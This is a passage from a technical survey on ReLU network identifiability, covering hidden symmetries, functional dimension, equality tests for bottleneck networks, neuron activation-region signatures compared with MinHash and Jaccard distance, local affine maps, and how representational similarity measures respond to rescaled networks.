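The theorem does determine the functional dimension of these architectures. For given weights and a finite set of inputs, the derivatives of every output with respect to every parameter form a matrix. Its rank counts the independent ways in which small changes to the weights can change the outputs. The functional dimension is the largest rank over all choices of weights and inputs. It cannot exceed the number of parameters minus the number of hidden neurons, because rescaling each hidden neuron gives one independent way to change the weights without changing the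 function. Grillo and Montúfar prove that the architectures in their theorem reach this limit. For the digit classifier with hidden layers of 300 and 100 neurons, the functional dimension is 266,210, the same as its number of independent path products.

The rank at particular weights can be lower. B has 11 parameters and three hidden neurons, which would allow eight dimensions. But the biases of neurons 1 and 3 can change together without affecting the function, so small changes to the weights of B produce only a seven-dimensional family of functions.

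*Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* estimates the functional dimension at random initial weights. The results suggest that the probability that a network has no hidden symmetries falls towards zero as depth increases, and rises towards one as the width and the number of inputs increase together. The paper also describes several ways hidden symmetries arise.

A neuron after the first hidden layer outputs zero for every input if its weights and bias are all negative, because the previous layer's outputs are never negative. Small changes to its weights then don't change the network's function.

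Two neurons in consecutive layers may never be on at the same time, which makes the weight between them irrelevant. For example, in

max(0, −max(0, x) + max(0, −x − 1) − 1),

the outer neuron is on only when x < −2, where max(0, x) is zero. Changing the weight of max(0, x) from −1 to −5 therefore leaves the function the same.

A later layer can also erase bends that earlier layers created, as neuron 3 does in B. Finally, a layer's outputs may all lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. For example, if the second neuron's output is always twice the first's, the next layer's weights w₁ and w₂ on them affect the function only through the sum w₁ + 2w₂.

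### Minimal networks with hidden symmetries

A network is minimal if removing neurons from its architecture leaves no choice of weights that computes the same function. Every identifiable network is minimal, because if a smaller network could compute the function, adding neurons with outgoing weights of zero would restore the original size without changing the function, and the incoming weights of those neurons could take any values.

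Minimal weights are not always identifiable. Grillo and Montúfar consider architectures with at least two inputs, two outputs and two hidden layers, where the last hidden layer has at least four neurons and every other hidden layer has at least two. Each of these architectures has a non-empty open set of weights that are minimal but not identifiable.

In this construction, two neurons in the last hidden layer have only positive weights and biases, and their inputs are never negative, so they are always on. Let W contain their incoming weights and biases, and V their outgoing weights. Their contribution to the output depends only on the product VW. If M is an invertible 2 × 2 matrix close to the identity, replacing W by MW and V by VM⁻¹ leaves this product the same. M has four degrees of freedom, of which two correspond to ordinary rescaling and the other two are hidden symmetries.

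Still, the network needs both neurons to realise most of these functions. The hidden symmetries make the dimension of this set of functions two less than the functional dimension of the architecture, but removing a neuron from any hidden layer lowers the functional dimension by at least three. Smaller networks can therefore realise at most a lower-dimensional subset of these functions.

### The complete fiber with two hidden layers

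Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe all the generic weights in a fiber for three-layer bottleneck networks. These networks have two hidden layers and an output layer, and the first hidden layer is no wider than the input. For generic weights, the first hidden layer can therefore produce every combination of non-negative values, which makes the second layer much easier to analyse.

If the first hidden layer has at least two neurons, generic weights have a hidden symmetry exactly when one of these sign patterns appears in the second hidden layer:

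1. A neuron has only negative weights and a negative bias, so it is never on.
2. A neuron has only positive weights and a positive bias, so it is always on.
3. All the neurons have a positive weight from the same first-layer neuron, and all their other weights and biases are negative. They then hide that neuron's boundary.

Because only the signs matter, it is possible to calculate the share of identifiable weights. Every sign pattern has the same volume in a ball centred at zero, so for hidden widths n₁ and n₂ the share is

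(1 − 2⁻ⁿ¹)ⁿ² − n₁·2⁻ⁿ²⁽ⁿ¹⁺¹⁾,

where n1 and n2 in the exponents stand for n₁ and n₂. The first term excludes neurons that are always on or never on, and the second removes the networks that hide a boundary. Gegenfurtner and colleagues give upper and lower bounds, and the exact values lie between them:

| First hidden width | Second hidden width | Identifiable share |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% |
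| 2 | 2 | 53.1% |
| 4 | 4 | 77.2% |
| 10 | 10 | 99.0% |
| 10 | 100 | 90.7% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 37.6% |

A wider first layer raises the share because a neuron with more incoming weights is less likely to be always on or never on. Going from one second-layer neuron to two also raises it, because a boundary stays hidden only if every second-layer neuron hides it. Beyond two, the share falls, since each extra neuron might be always on or never on. These figures apply to weights drawn at random, and training may favour some signs over others.

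Network B has the third sign pattern because neuron 3 hides neuron 1's boundary. Adding t to neuron 1's bias and subtracting 2t from neuron 3's bias of −2 preserves the function for every t ≥ −1. The earlier example, which changed the biases to −5.5 and −1, is the case t = −0.5. If t < −1, neuron 3's bias would be positive, and neuron 3 would switch on at some inputs where neuron 1 is off.

When the second hidden layer has only one neuron, a further change is possible. For B, it gives

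g(x) = max(0, max(0, 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 10) − max(0, −x₂) − 2).

Neuron 2 is now active on the other side of its boundary, and neuron 1's boundary has a different direction. Wherever the output is positive, it is still 6x₁ + 7x₂ − 12 above the x₁-axis and 6x₁ + 8x₂ − 12 below it. The function therefore does not determine even the direction of neuron 1's boundary.

Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that no other generic possibilities exist. Apart from permutation and rescaling, the generic weights for B's function lie on two half-lines, one for each direction of neuron 2, and t varies along each. If the second layer has two or more neurons, their boundaries include parallel pieces that determine the direction of the hidden boundary, so only its position remains free.

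### Testing two bottleneck networks for equality

This description of the fibers gives Gegenfurtner and colleagues a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether two generic sets of weights in the same bottleneck architecture compute the same function. Their results lead to a test with these steps:

1. Remove any second-layer neurons that are never on.
2. Use the signs to check whether the second layer hides a first-layer boundary. If this happens in only one of the networks, the functions differ.
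3. If neither network hides a boundary, match their first-layer neurons by normalised weights. If they do not match, the functions differ. Otherwise, give both first layers the same order and scale, then compare the hyperplane representations of the remaining layers on non-negative inputs.
4. If both networks hide a boundary, check whether shifting it turns one network into the other, up to permutation and rescaling. With a single second-layer neuron, also allow the change of directions described above.

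The test does not require trying every order of the neurons or listing every linear region. Step 4 does not require searching through combinations of direction changes, because each visible first-layer neuron either matches its counterpart or is its reverse. Comparing hyperplane representations in step 3 also handles always-on neurons, whose individual weights may differ even when the functions agree.

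The algorithm relies on the first layer producing every combination of non-negative values. The possible outputs of a wider first layer form a union of many polyhedral pieces, and Gegenfurtner and colleagues expect the number of relevant activation patterns to grow exponentially.

### Identifiable pairs in a non-identifiable network

For networks with polynomial activations, checking each pair of consecutive layers is enough to establish identifiability. Gegenfurtner and colleagues prove that this does not work for ReLU networks. If the widths do not increase from the input to the second hidden layer, there are networks with three hidden layers in which layers 1 and 2 are identifiable as a pair, and so are layers 2 and 3, but all three together are not.

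This is because a pair of layers can receive inputs that never occur inside the full network. Suppose all the weights and biases of the second layer are positive. The second layer's outputs are directly visible in the first pair, so a change in that layer's biases would show. The second pair can receive negative inputs, so the second layer's neurons switch off at some inputs and their boundaries can be visible.

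In the full network, the second layer receives only non-negative values from the first, and the second-layer neurons are always active. Adding 0.1 to the bias of one of these neurons and subtracting 0.1 times its outgoing weights from the third-layer biases therefore leaves the function unchanged, even though the same adjustment would be detectable in either pair.

### The same function in different architectures

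Identifiability concerns weights in one architecture, but networks of different depths can also compute the same function. For example,

max(0, 1 − max(0, 1 − x)) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1).

Both sides limit x to the range from 0 to 1, but the left side uses two hidden layers and the right side only one.

For some weights, the function determines how many layers are necessary. Grillo and Montúfar prove that if an architecture's input and hidden layers all have width at least two, there is an open set of weights for which no shallower network with generic weights, however wide, can compute the same function. These functions have a chain of boundaries in which each bends where it meets the previous one, so every boundary in the chain needs its own layer.

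If the weights are not generic, the function may not determine this order. The breakpoints of min(0, max(x₂ − x₁ + 1, −x₂)) are three half-lines that start at (1, 0). For each half-line, Grillo and Montúfar give a network for this function in which that half-line comes from the first hidden layer and the other two come from the second.

*Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic* (Zhang and Bölcskei, 2026) characterises all such equivalences for non-degenerate networks whose inputs lie between 0 and 1. It translates each network into a formula of a logic in which truth values can be any number from 0 to 1, "or" is min(1, x + y), "and" is max(0, x + y − 1), and "not" is 1 − x. Two networks compute the same function on these inputs exactly when a finite sequence of logical rules turns one formula into the other. Networks with integer weights need only the basic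 rules, while rational and real weights need additional rules for division and scaling.

One of the basic rules equates two ways of writing the larger of x and y:

min(1, max(0, x − y) + y) = min(1, max(0, y − x) + x).

Without the outer minimum, this rule is the identity behind network C, with z = x − y. The minimum extends the rule to changes that involve several layers. The theorem guarantees that a sequence of rules exists whenever two networks are equivalent, but not that the sequence is short, so the theorem alone does not give a fast equality test.

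## Activation regions as signatures of neurons

Two networks trained separately almost never compute exactly the same function, so comparing them requires a measure of distance. Kutomanov builds one from each neuron's activation region, the set of inputs at which the neuron is on. Rescaling does not change this set, because multiplying a neuron's sum w·x + b by a positive number does not change its sign.

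The activation region of a neuron in the first hidden layer is a half-space, which determines the neuron's normalised incoming weights and offset. The region therefore contains the same information as these parameters, but comparing neurons by region instead of by weights makes two neurons close if they are active on nearly the same inputs.

### Recording and comparing signatures

Comparing the regions exactly would require the volumes of their overlaps, which are impractical to compute when there are many inputs. Kutomanov therefore uses a sample:

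1. Normalise the weights of both networks.
2. Choose N inputs. For each neuron, write 1 for every input at which it is on and 0 for every other input. This list is the neuron's signature.
3. Set aside the neurons that are off at every sample input ("dead" neurons) and those that are on at every one. Where several neurons have the same signature, keep only one.
4. Compress the signatures with a technique called MinHash.
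5. Estimate the Jaccard distance between each neuron of one layer and each neuron of the other.
6. Pair the neurons with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the pairing with the smallest total distance.
7. Average the distances within the pairs. The result is the layer distance, which lies between 0 and 1.

In the first hidden layer, step 1 makes no difference to the signatures, since normalising is itself a rescaling.

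Here are the signatures of network A's two neurons at six inputs, with a random ranking of the inputs for use below:

| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Random rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| (0, 2) | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| (4, −1) | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| (−1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a neuron's signature, and each row is the activation pattern at one input. *Unsupervised Representation Learning via Neural Activation Coding* (2021) compares rows rather than columns, measuring the distance between two inputs by the number of neurons whose states differ (the Hamming distance).

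The Jaccard distance between two neurons is

1 − (number of inputs where both are on) / (number of inputs where at least one is on).

For the two neurons of A, the distance is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Inputs where both neurons are off do not count, so swapping "on" and "off" can change the distance. Two neurons that are each on at a separate 1% of the inputs have distance 1, while two that are each off at a separate 1% have distance 0.02.

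MinHash estimates this distance from short summaries. It ranks the sample inputs at random and records the lowest rank among the inputs that switch each neuron on. In the table, this is 2 for neuron 1 and 3 for neuron 2. The two numbers are equal exactly when the lowest-ranked of the five inputs that switch on at least one neuron is among the two that switch on both. The probability of this is 2/5, or one minus the Jaccard distance. Repeating this with K random rankings gives K numbers per neuron, and the share of rankings for which two neurons' numbers differ estimates their distance. In practice, the rankings are replaced by hash functions, which assign scrambled numbers to the inputs.

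The Jaccard distance satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance between two sets is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third set. Kosub (2016), in *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance*, gives two short proofs, which also work for areas and volumes. The MinHash estimates also satisfy the inequality as long as all the neurons share the same hash functions, because wherever the MinHash values for two neurons differ, the value for a third neuron must differ from at least one of them. This contradicts Kutomanov's statement that the estimates can violate the inequality by chance.

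### Error and cost

For a true distance d, the MinHash estimate has a standard deviation of √(d(1 − d)/K), which is at most 0.022 when K = 512. Kutomanov also proves that, if two true distances differ by g, their estimates are in the right order with a probability of at least

1 − 2·exp(−Kg²/2).

Guaranteeing the right order with 95% probability takes 738 hash functions for a gap of 0.1 and 2,951 for a gap of 0.05. With 512 hash functions, the guarantee holds only for gaps of about 0.12 or more.

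The sample itself adds another error. For M neurons with D inputs each, Kutomanov recommends a sample size N that satisfies

N ≥ (1/ε²)·[(D + 1)·ln(2eN/(D + 1)) + ln(2M/α)].

With probability 1 − α, the share of sample inputs that turn each neuron on is then within ε of the true share. For ε = 0.05 and α = 0.01, a layer of 2,048 neurons with 512 inputs needs 2,054,825 points. This bound is conservative because it covers every possible half-space at once. If the neurons are fixed before the sample is drawn, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, requires only about 2,600 points. Neither bound helps much with neurons that are rarely on, because an error of 0.05 can be larger than the true share.

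The approximate numbers of operations for such a layer, with 512 hash functions, are:

| Step | Formula | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Record the signatures of one layer | M·N·D | 2 × 10¹² |
| Compress them, if neurons are on half the time | M·K·N/2 | 1 × 10¹² |
| Estimate all distances between two layers | M²·K | 2 × 10⁹ |
| Pair the neurons | M³ | 9 × 10⁹ |

Preparing each layer takes almost all the computation. Comparing the full signatures would take about 8 × 10¹² single-bit operations, which is why Kutomanov uses MinHash. But an ordinary processor handles 64 bits at a time, so the count falls to about 1.3 × 10¹¹. For a single pair of layers, compressing the signatures takes more operations than this, so MinHash saves time only when comparing each layer with many others.

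### One function, different signatures

Networks C and C′ compute the same function, as shown earlier, but every neuron of C faces the opposite way in C′. Suppose the sample inputs are spread evenly over all directions from the origin. All the boundaries pass through the origin, so each activation region covers 180 degrees of directions. If the normals of two regions differ by δ degrees, the regions share 180 − δ degrees and together cover 180 + δ. Their Jaccard distance is therefore

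d = 1 − (180 − δ)/(180 + δ) = 2δ/(180 + δ).

The normals of C point in the directions 0°, 90° and 225°, and those of C′ point in the directions 180°, 270° and 45°. The angles between them are 45, 90 or 180 degrees, which give distances of 0.4, 0.667 and 1:

| | C′: 180° | C′: 270° | C′: 45° |
|---|---|---|---|
| C: 0° | 1 | 0.667 | 0.4 |
| C: 90° | 0.667 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C: 225° | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 |

The Hungarian algorithm, which Harold Kuhn published in 1955, finds the best pairing without trying them all:

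1. Subtract the smallest entry of each row from that row, then do the same for the columns. Every pairing uses one entry from each row and column, so this lowers all the totals equally.
2. Look for a set of zeros with exactly one in each row and column. If there is one, it is a best pairing.
3. If not, cover all the zeros with as few horizontal and vertical lines as possible. Subtract the smallest uncovered entry from every uncovered entry, add it to every entry where two lines cross, and return to step 2.

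Subtracting 0.4 from each row leaves zeros at the four entries that were 0.4. They are all in the last row or the last column, so lines through that row and column cover them, and at most two can belong to a pairing. The smallest uncovered entry is 0.267, and subtracting it from the uncovered entries creates zeros at the two that were 0.667. The zeros now allow a full pairing of 0° with 270°, 90° with 45°, and 225° with 180°. Its distances are 0.667, 0.4 and 0.4, so the layer distance is about 0.49, although the two networks compute the same function.

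### One set of signatures, different functions

The layer distance can also be 0 between networks that compute different functions. Changing the output weight of neuron 2 in A from −1 to 5 raises the output at (1, 1) from 3 to 9. Each neuron still switches on at the same inputs, so the layer distance between the old and new networks is 0 for every sample that distinguishes the neurons.

Kutomanov calls the layer distance a measure of functional similarity. Under the definitions in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, it measures representational similarity, because it compares what happens inside the networks rather than their outputs. Signatures describe for which inputs each neuron in a layer is on or off, but not how later layers use this information.

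Treating a region and its complement as the same would make the distance between C and C′ 0, since their boundaries are identical. But it would also make the distance 0 between A and the version of A with neuron 1 turned around, which computes a different function. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) argues for combining internal and functional comparisons. It examines stitching, which feeds the hidden outputs of one network into the later layers of another and measures how well the combined network performs.

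Setting neurons aside in step 3 removes some hidden symmetries. For example, if one network splits a neuron into two copies, each with half the outgoing weight, only one copy remains and the distance does not change. But step 3 also removes neurons that are always on, even though they can add any affine map to the output.

This step can also leave two layers with different numbers of neurons, even if their architectures are the same. The matching then ignores the surplus neurons in the larger layer. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) shows that scores of this kind tend to make a wide layer look similar to any other layer. In the six-input example, a layer containing only neuron 1 and a layer containing only neuron 2 are each at distance 0 from A's full layer but at distance 0.6 from each other, so the layer distance violates the triangle inequality.

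Khosla and Williams solve this problem by letting neurons match partially. Each layer has a total weight of 1, divided equally among its neurons, and the method moves the weight of one layer onto the other so that the sum of weight times distance is as small as possible. With Jaccard distances, half the weight of the layer with only neuron 1 moves to neuron 2, at a distance of 0.6. That layer is therefore 0.3 from A's layer, and the triangle inequality holds again. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) extends partial matching to whole layers, so it can compare networks of different depths.

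### The ellipse experiment

Kutomanov tested the method on two networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 32 ReLU neurons and one output. Their task was to classify points as inside or outside the ellipse x₁²/9 + x₂²/16 = 1. The sample consisted of 16,000 points in the square where both coordinates lie between −10 and 10, slightly more than the 15,823 the formula requires. Latin hypercube sampling spread the points out by dividing the range of each coordinate into as many equal slices as there are points and putting one point in each slice.

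The training and test data came from the same points. After 20 epochs, both networks had a test accuracy of about 0.99. But the ellipse covers only 9.4% of the square, so always answering "outside" would give an accuracy of about 0.91. Plots of the neurons' boundaries showed clearly different arrangements in the two networks.

The reported layer distance was 0.1696 using MinHash with 512 hash functions and 0.1560 using exact Jaccard distances. But the matched distances listed in the paper average 0.180 with MinHash and 0.183 with exact distances. Both methods chose the same partner for 28 of the 32 neurons. Over all 1,024 possible pairs, the MinHash estimates were off by 0.014 on average, about as much as the formula for the standard deviation predicts.

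The matched distances vary widely around the average. Half of the exact distances are below 0.1, but two are about 0.82. For boundaries through the centre of the square, distances of 0.1 and 0.82 would correspond to angles of roughly 10 and 125 degrees. Many neurons therefore have a close counterpart in the other network, but two are paired only because the matching must give each neuron a partner.

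### What distance would chance produce?

Kutomanov's only check was the comparison with exact distances. Kutomanov did not test an untrained pair of networks, a pair trained on different tasks or another similarity measure. In the introduction, Kutomanov also announces a test of robustness to small weight changes, but the results do not include one. Testing two networks is enough to show that the method runs and that MinHash approximates the exact distances well, but not how much the layer distance varies between training runs or whether 0.17 is low.

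The matching itself lowers the distance, because it picks the best of many pairings. *Random Euclidean matching problems in one dimension* (Caracciolo, D'Achille and Sicuro, 2017) studies the best matching between two sets of N random points on an interval or a circle. The average squared distance between matched points falls in proportion to 1/N, so wider layers can look more similar by chance.

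Random half-planes show roughly how large this effect is. Suppose two layers each have 32 neurons whose boundaries pass through the origin in random directions. The average Jaccard distance between two neurons chosen at random is 0.61. Pairing the neurons in order of angle reduces the average angle between partners to about 28 degrees, so the layer distance, which uses the best matching, is at most about 0.27. The boundaries in the ellipse experiment do not all pass through the origin, so their chance level may differ, but a distance of 0.17 is less impressive compared with 0.27 than with 0.61.

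Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that a similarity score has no clear meaning without such a baseline. They shuffle the inputs for one network, so that its responses no longer correspond to those of the other, and recompute the score. If the reported score is the best of many comparisons, the shuffled data must go through the same selection. With this correction, much of the similarity earlier work had found between large models disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained.

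Shuffling would be too lenient a baseline for signatures, because it destroys the half-planes as well as any similarity that comes from training. After shuffling, two neurons that are each on at half the inputs would have a distance of about 0.67, whichever neurons the algorithm paired. Even random half-planes have much smaller distances. An untrained pair of networks would be a stricter baseline. Cui, Kumar and colleagues found that two common similarity measures can rate completely random networks as highly similar, because both networks receive inputs with the same structure.

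Khosla and Williams provide better evidence that separately trained networks develop similar neurons. They matched the neurons of image classifiers by their responses, then gradually rotated the responses of one network, which mixes its neurons but preserves the overall geometry. The match steadily worsened as the rotation increased. This happened in early and late layers, and for networks with different starting weights, architectures or training data. However, their measure uses the size of the responses, so it does not directly test on/off signatures.

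### The choice of sample

The distance between two neurons depends heavily on the range of the sample. Suppose one neuron is on where x₁ > 0 and another where x₁ > 1. Their Jaccard distance is 0.1 on a square from −10 to 10, but 0.5 on a square from −2 to 2. In the ellipse experiment, about nine-tenths of the sample lies outside the ellipse, so differences near its edge have relatively little effect on the result.

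A sample can also miss a neuron. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, step 3 sets neuron 1 of A aside as dead. Kutomanov recommends real data for studying how a network behaves in use, evenly spread points for studying its neurons in general, and both for a fuller comparison. With many inputs, evenly spread points may look nothing like the data, and real data may leave large parts of the input space unexamined.

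Deeper layers also pose a problem because the order of their inputs is arbitrary. Kutomanov defines the region and the sample in the layer's own input space, whose coordinates are the previous layer's outputs. Neuron 3 of network B has weights (2, −1) and bias −2, so it is on when the previous layer outputs (3, 1). If neurons 1 and 2 swap places, its weights become (−1, 2), and it is off at the same point. Using the same set of points for both versions would therefore give the same neuron different signatures. Passing the same network inputs through each version avoids this, because the previous layer's outputs then swap along with the weights.

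### Small changes in the weights

A small change in a neuron's weights usually moves its boundary slightly, and the signature changes only at sample points between the old and new boundaries. In the earlier sorting example, turning one of the two neurons by 0.16 degrees reversed their order. With zero biases and inputs spread evenly over all directions, the Jaccard distance between that neuron's old and new activation regions is 0.0018, so the layer distance for the two neurons is at most 0.0009.

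The best pairing can still change suddenly. C and C′ have two equally good pairings, and turning one neuron slightly can make one better than the other. But the total distance of each pairing varies continuously with the activation regions, so the layer distance, which is the smallest total, does too, even where the best pairing changes. This is consistent with the theorem that every canonical order must jump, because the method gives a distance between two layers, not a canonical order for the neurons in one.

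This stability has two exceptions. A change at a single sample point can add a neuron to the comparison or remove it, because dead, always-on and duplicate neurons are excluded. And if a neuron's incoming weights are tiny, a tiny change to them can rotate its boundary by a large angle. For example, the two almost silent neurons from the earlier comparison of balancing and normalisation have boundaries 90 degrees apart, which gives a Jaccard distance of 0.667 for inputs spread evenly over all directions.

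## The affine map a network applies near an input

The local affine map is the function Jx + c that the whole network computes near a given input, where J is the slope matrix and c is a constant. It is defined without reference to individual neurons, but unlike neuron signatures, it reflects how later layers use each neuron's output.

### From an activation pattern to a formula

At a given input, the ReLUs of layer k act as multiplication by Dₖ, the diagonal matrix of on/off states from the formula for gradient jumps. In a network with m hidden layers, multiplying out the layers gives

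J = Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘ ⋯ D₁W₁,

c = bₘ₊₁ + Wₘ₊₁Dₘbₘ + Wₘ₊₁DₘWₘDₘ₋₁bₘ₋₁ + ⋯

The last term of c starts from b₁. At (1, 1), both hidden neurons of network A are on, so D₁ is the identity matrix. The sum into the first neuron has slope (3, 4) and constant −5, and the sum into the second has slope (0, 1) and constant 0. Combining these with the output weights 2 and −1 gives J = 2·(3, 4) − (0, 1) = (6, 7) and c = 2·(−5) − 0 = −10. The output at (1, 1) is therefore 6 + 7 − 10 = 3.

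The function's values near an input give the same numbers without using the weights. Here f(1, 1) = 3, f(1.1, 1) = 3.6 and f(1, 1.1) = 3.7, so the slopes are 6 and 7, and c = 3 − 6 − 7 = −10. In general, J is the matrix of derivatives at x, and c = f(x) − Jx. Two affine maps that agree on a small ball around x agree everywhere, so the function's values near x determine J and c uniquely.

Two networks that compute the same function near x therefore have the same local affine map at x, whatever their weights or architectures. For example, networks C and C′ have opposite activation patterns at (1, 2), but both have J = (1, 1) and c = 0 there.

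### Affine splines

In *Mad Max*, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) describe deep networks in terms of affine splines, which are piecewise affine functions. Their building block is the max-affine spline, which at each input equals the largest of several affine functions. Every convex piecewise affine function has this form. The affine functions also determine the regions, since each region is where one of them is the largest.

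A ReLU neuron outputs the larger of 0 and the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias, so each layer of a ReLU network is a set of max-affine splines. The network is a composition of these layers and need not be convex, even though each spline is. Balestriero and Baraniuk show that max-pooling, convolutional and residual networks also have a local affine map at each input.

They read each row of J as a template for one class. The row has one entry per input coordinate, and the network scores the class by taking the inner product of the template and the input, then adding a constant. Unlike a linear classifier's templates, these change from region to region. They also add a training penalty that pushes the templates of different classes towards being orthogonal, and report better classification and less overfitting on three standard image datasets. An appendix of *Understanding the Importance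 of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reviews the theory as background.

### Networks as points in a moduli space

A second line of work uses quiver representations, from algebra. A quiver is a directed graph, and a representation of it assigns a vector space to each vertex and a linear map to each arrow. In *The Representation Theory of Neural Networks*, Armenta and Jodoin (2020) use one vertex per neuron and a one-dimensional space at each vertex, so the linear map on each arrow is a single number, its weight. They define a network as such a representation together with activation functions.

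Two networks are isomorphic if one can be turned into the other by choosing a non-zero factor τ for each hidden neuron, multiplying the neuron's incoming weights and bias by τ, dividing its outgoing weights by τ, and replacing its activation function f(z) with τ·f(z/τ). Armenta and Jodoin prove that isomorphic networks compute the same function. A positive τ leaves a ReLU unchanged, so the operation is ordinary rescaling. A negative τ turns max(0, z) into min(0, z). In network A, for example, −2·min(0, −3x₁ − 4x₂ + 5) can replace the term 2·max(0, 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5). Reversing the same signs but keeping the ReLU would change the network's output, as the path products showed. Reordering neurons isn't an isomorphism in this sense, because it relabels the graph.

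Each point in a moduli space stands for a class of equivalent objects, here isomorphic representations. The dimension of this space is the number of arrows minus the number of hidden neurons. For network A, that is 9 − 2 = 7, the number of degrees of freedom found earlier. The construction excludes some representations with too many zero weights.

Each input also has a point in this space. To find it, Armenta and Jodoin multiply the weights on arrows that leave an input by that input's value, and the weights on arrows that leave a hidden neuron by the neuron's output divided by its sum before activation. For a ReLU, this ratio is 1 or 0. At (4, −1), the arrows into neuron 1 of network A have new weights 12, −4 and −5, and its outgoing arrow keeps its weight of 2. Neuron 2 is off, so its outgoing arrow has weight 0. Feeding 1 into every input and bias and ignoring the activation functions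 gives 2·(12 − 4 − 5) = 6, which is A's output at (4, −1). This calculation is linear because the new weights already include the effect of the activation functions.

Armenta, Brüstle and colleagues (2021) prove in *Double Framed Moduli Spaces of Quiver Representations* that the coordinates of the moduli space are products along paths, and that the output is linear in them. At (4, −1), the products through neuron 1 are 24, −8 and −10, which add up to 6.

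Because the general construction allows negative factors, Armenta and colleagues define a separate moduli space for ReLU networks that allows only positive factors. Its points are the networks in which each hidden neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have equal sums of squares. This is the balanced form described earlier, except that the bias counts as an incoming weight. The two descriptions obtained from the algebra also have elementary derivations, but the algebra adds a common framework for other architectures and activation functions.

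### The knowledge matrix

Leblanc, Rasolomanana and Armenta (2024), in *Hidden Activations Are Not Enough*, collapse the representation of an input into a single matrix. Armenta (2026), in *Hidden Activations are not Enough I*, studies this knowledge matrix in detail and writes it as

M(x) = [J·diag(x) | c].

Multiplying J by diag(x) scales column i of J by xᵢ, and the last column holds the constants. The matrix has one row per output, and each row sums to that output. For network A at (1, 1), the matrix is [6, 7, −10], which sums to 3. At (4, −1), it is [24, −8, −10], which sums to 6.

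The first columns equal gradient×input, a standard method for attributing an output to the inputs. The last column is the sum of each bias times the output's derivative with respect to that bias. In A at (1, 1), the bias of neuron 1 is −5 and the output grows by 2 for each unit added to that bias, so their product is −10. Armenta notes that this split was already known, and that gradient×input with a bias column has the same invariance. The contribution is to arrange these values in one matrix and analyze what that matrix determines.

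If two networks compute the same function near x, and x doesn't lie on the boundary of any neuron in either network, their knowledge matrices at x are equal. Without the boundary condition, the matrices can differ. For example, the network max(0, x − 1) − max(0, 1 − x) + 1 equals the function x everywhere, but at x = 1 both of its hidden neurons have a sum of zero and count as off. Its matrix there is [0 | 1], while the matrix for the function x is [1 | 0]. At x = 1.1 both matrices are [1.1 | 0]. The inputs where such exceptions occur have zero volume in the input space.

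Conversely, M(x) determines J and c if no input coordinate is zero. At (0, 2), network A still has J = (6, 7), but the matrix is [0, 14, −10], so the slope 6 is lost. This can affect many columns in raw images with black pixels. Shifting the inputs so that black is no longer zero avoids the loss but changes the matrix. For example, if one adds 1 to both inputs of A and adjusts the biases to compensate, the matrix for the original point (1, 1) becomes [12, 14, −23], although J is still (6, 7). Storing J and c separately would preserve all the slopes but lose the simple row sums.

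Hidden activations don't reliably describe a network's function. Rescaling changes them without changing the function, and Armenta proves that they don't determine the local affine map either. For example, if neuron 1 of A instead has incoming weights (4, 5) and bias −7, then at (1, 1) the hidden neurons still give 2 and 1 and the output is still 3, but the knowledge matrix is now [8, 9, −14].

The matrix also adds together paths that start at the same input. The networks max(0, x) + 2·max(0, x) and 1.5·max(0, x) + 1.5·max(0, x) are not isomorphic, even after reordering their neurons, but both have the matrix [3x | 0] when x is positive. Armenta uses such a pair to show exactly what information the matrix loses, whereas Leblanc and colleagues had stated that it loses none. This loss is an advantage when describing the function, because the two networks differ only in how they divide the same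 output among their neurons.

### Close outputs, distant slopes

The local affine map is not stable. Armenta proves that two networks whose outputs differ by at most ε everywhere can have knowledge matrices arbitrarily far apart at any non-zero input. To see why, add the following ramp to network A:

max(0, 1000(x₁ − 1) + 0.0005) − max(0, 1000(x₁ − 1) − 0.0005).

The ramp never exceeds 0.001, but at (1, 1) it raises the first slope from 6 to 1,006.

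In the other direction, the length of the change in the output is at most √(d + 1) times the length of the change in the matrix, where d is the number of inputs and the matrix is treated as one long list of numbers. For a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, d is 150,528 and the factor is about 388, so the bound is weak unless the matrices are very close.

The matrix can also jump when the input moves slightly. The point (1, 0.5) lies on the boundary of neuron 1 in A. The matrix is close to [0, −0.5, 0] just on the "off" side and [6, 3.5, −10] just on the "on" side. The jump is [6, 4, −10], whose entries add up to zero because the output is continuous there.

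### Similarity measures and rescaled copies

Researchers often compare networks through their penultimate features, the values that enter the output layer. A similarity measure that depended only on the function a network computes would find no difference between the network and a rescaled copy. Armenta tested this on three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. He made 50 copies of each, rescaled by random factors between 0 and 2, and compared each copy's features with the original's on 25,000 images.

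The test used nine measures. The table gives seven of them, with ranges across the three networks or pairs of networks. It omits the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which gave no usable result, and angular CKA, which only restates CKA as an angle. The last column comes from a separate comparison of the original networks with each other.

| Measure | Value if identical | Rescaled copy | Different architectures |
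|---|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Bures similarity | 1 | 0.92–0.96 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Distance correlation | 1 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.59–0.75 |
| Rank correlation of distances (RSA) | 1 | 0.84–0.96 | 0.33–0.52 |
| Procrustes distance | 0 | 632–1,471 | not computed |
| Soft matching distance | 0 | 22–61 | 64–124 |
| Difference between output probabilities | 0 | at most 0.001 | 0.34–0.39 |

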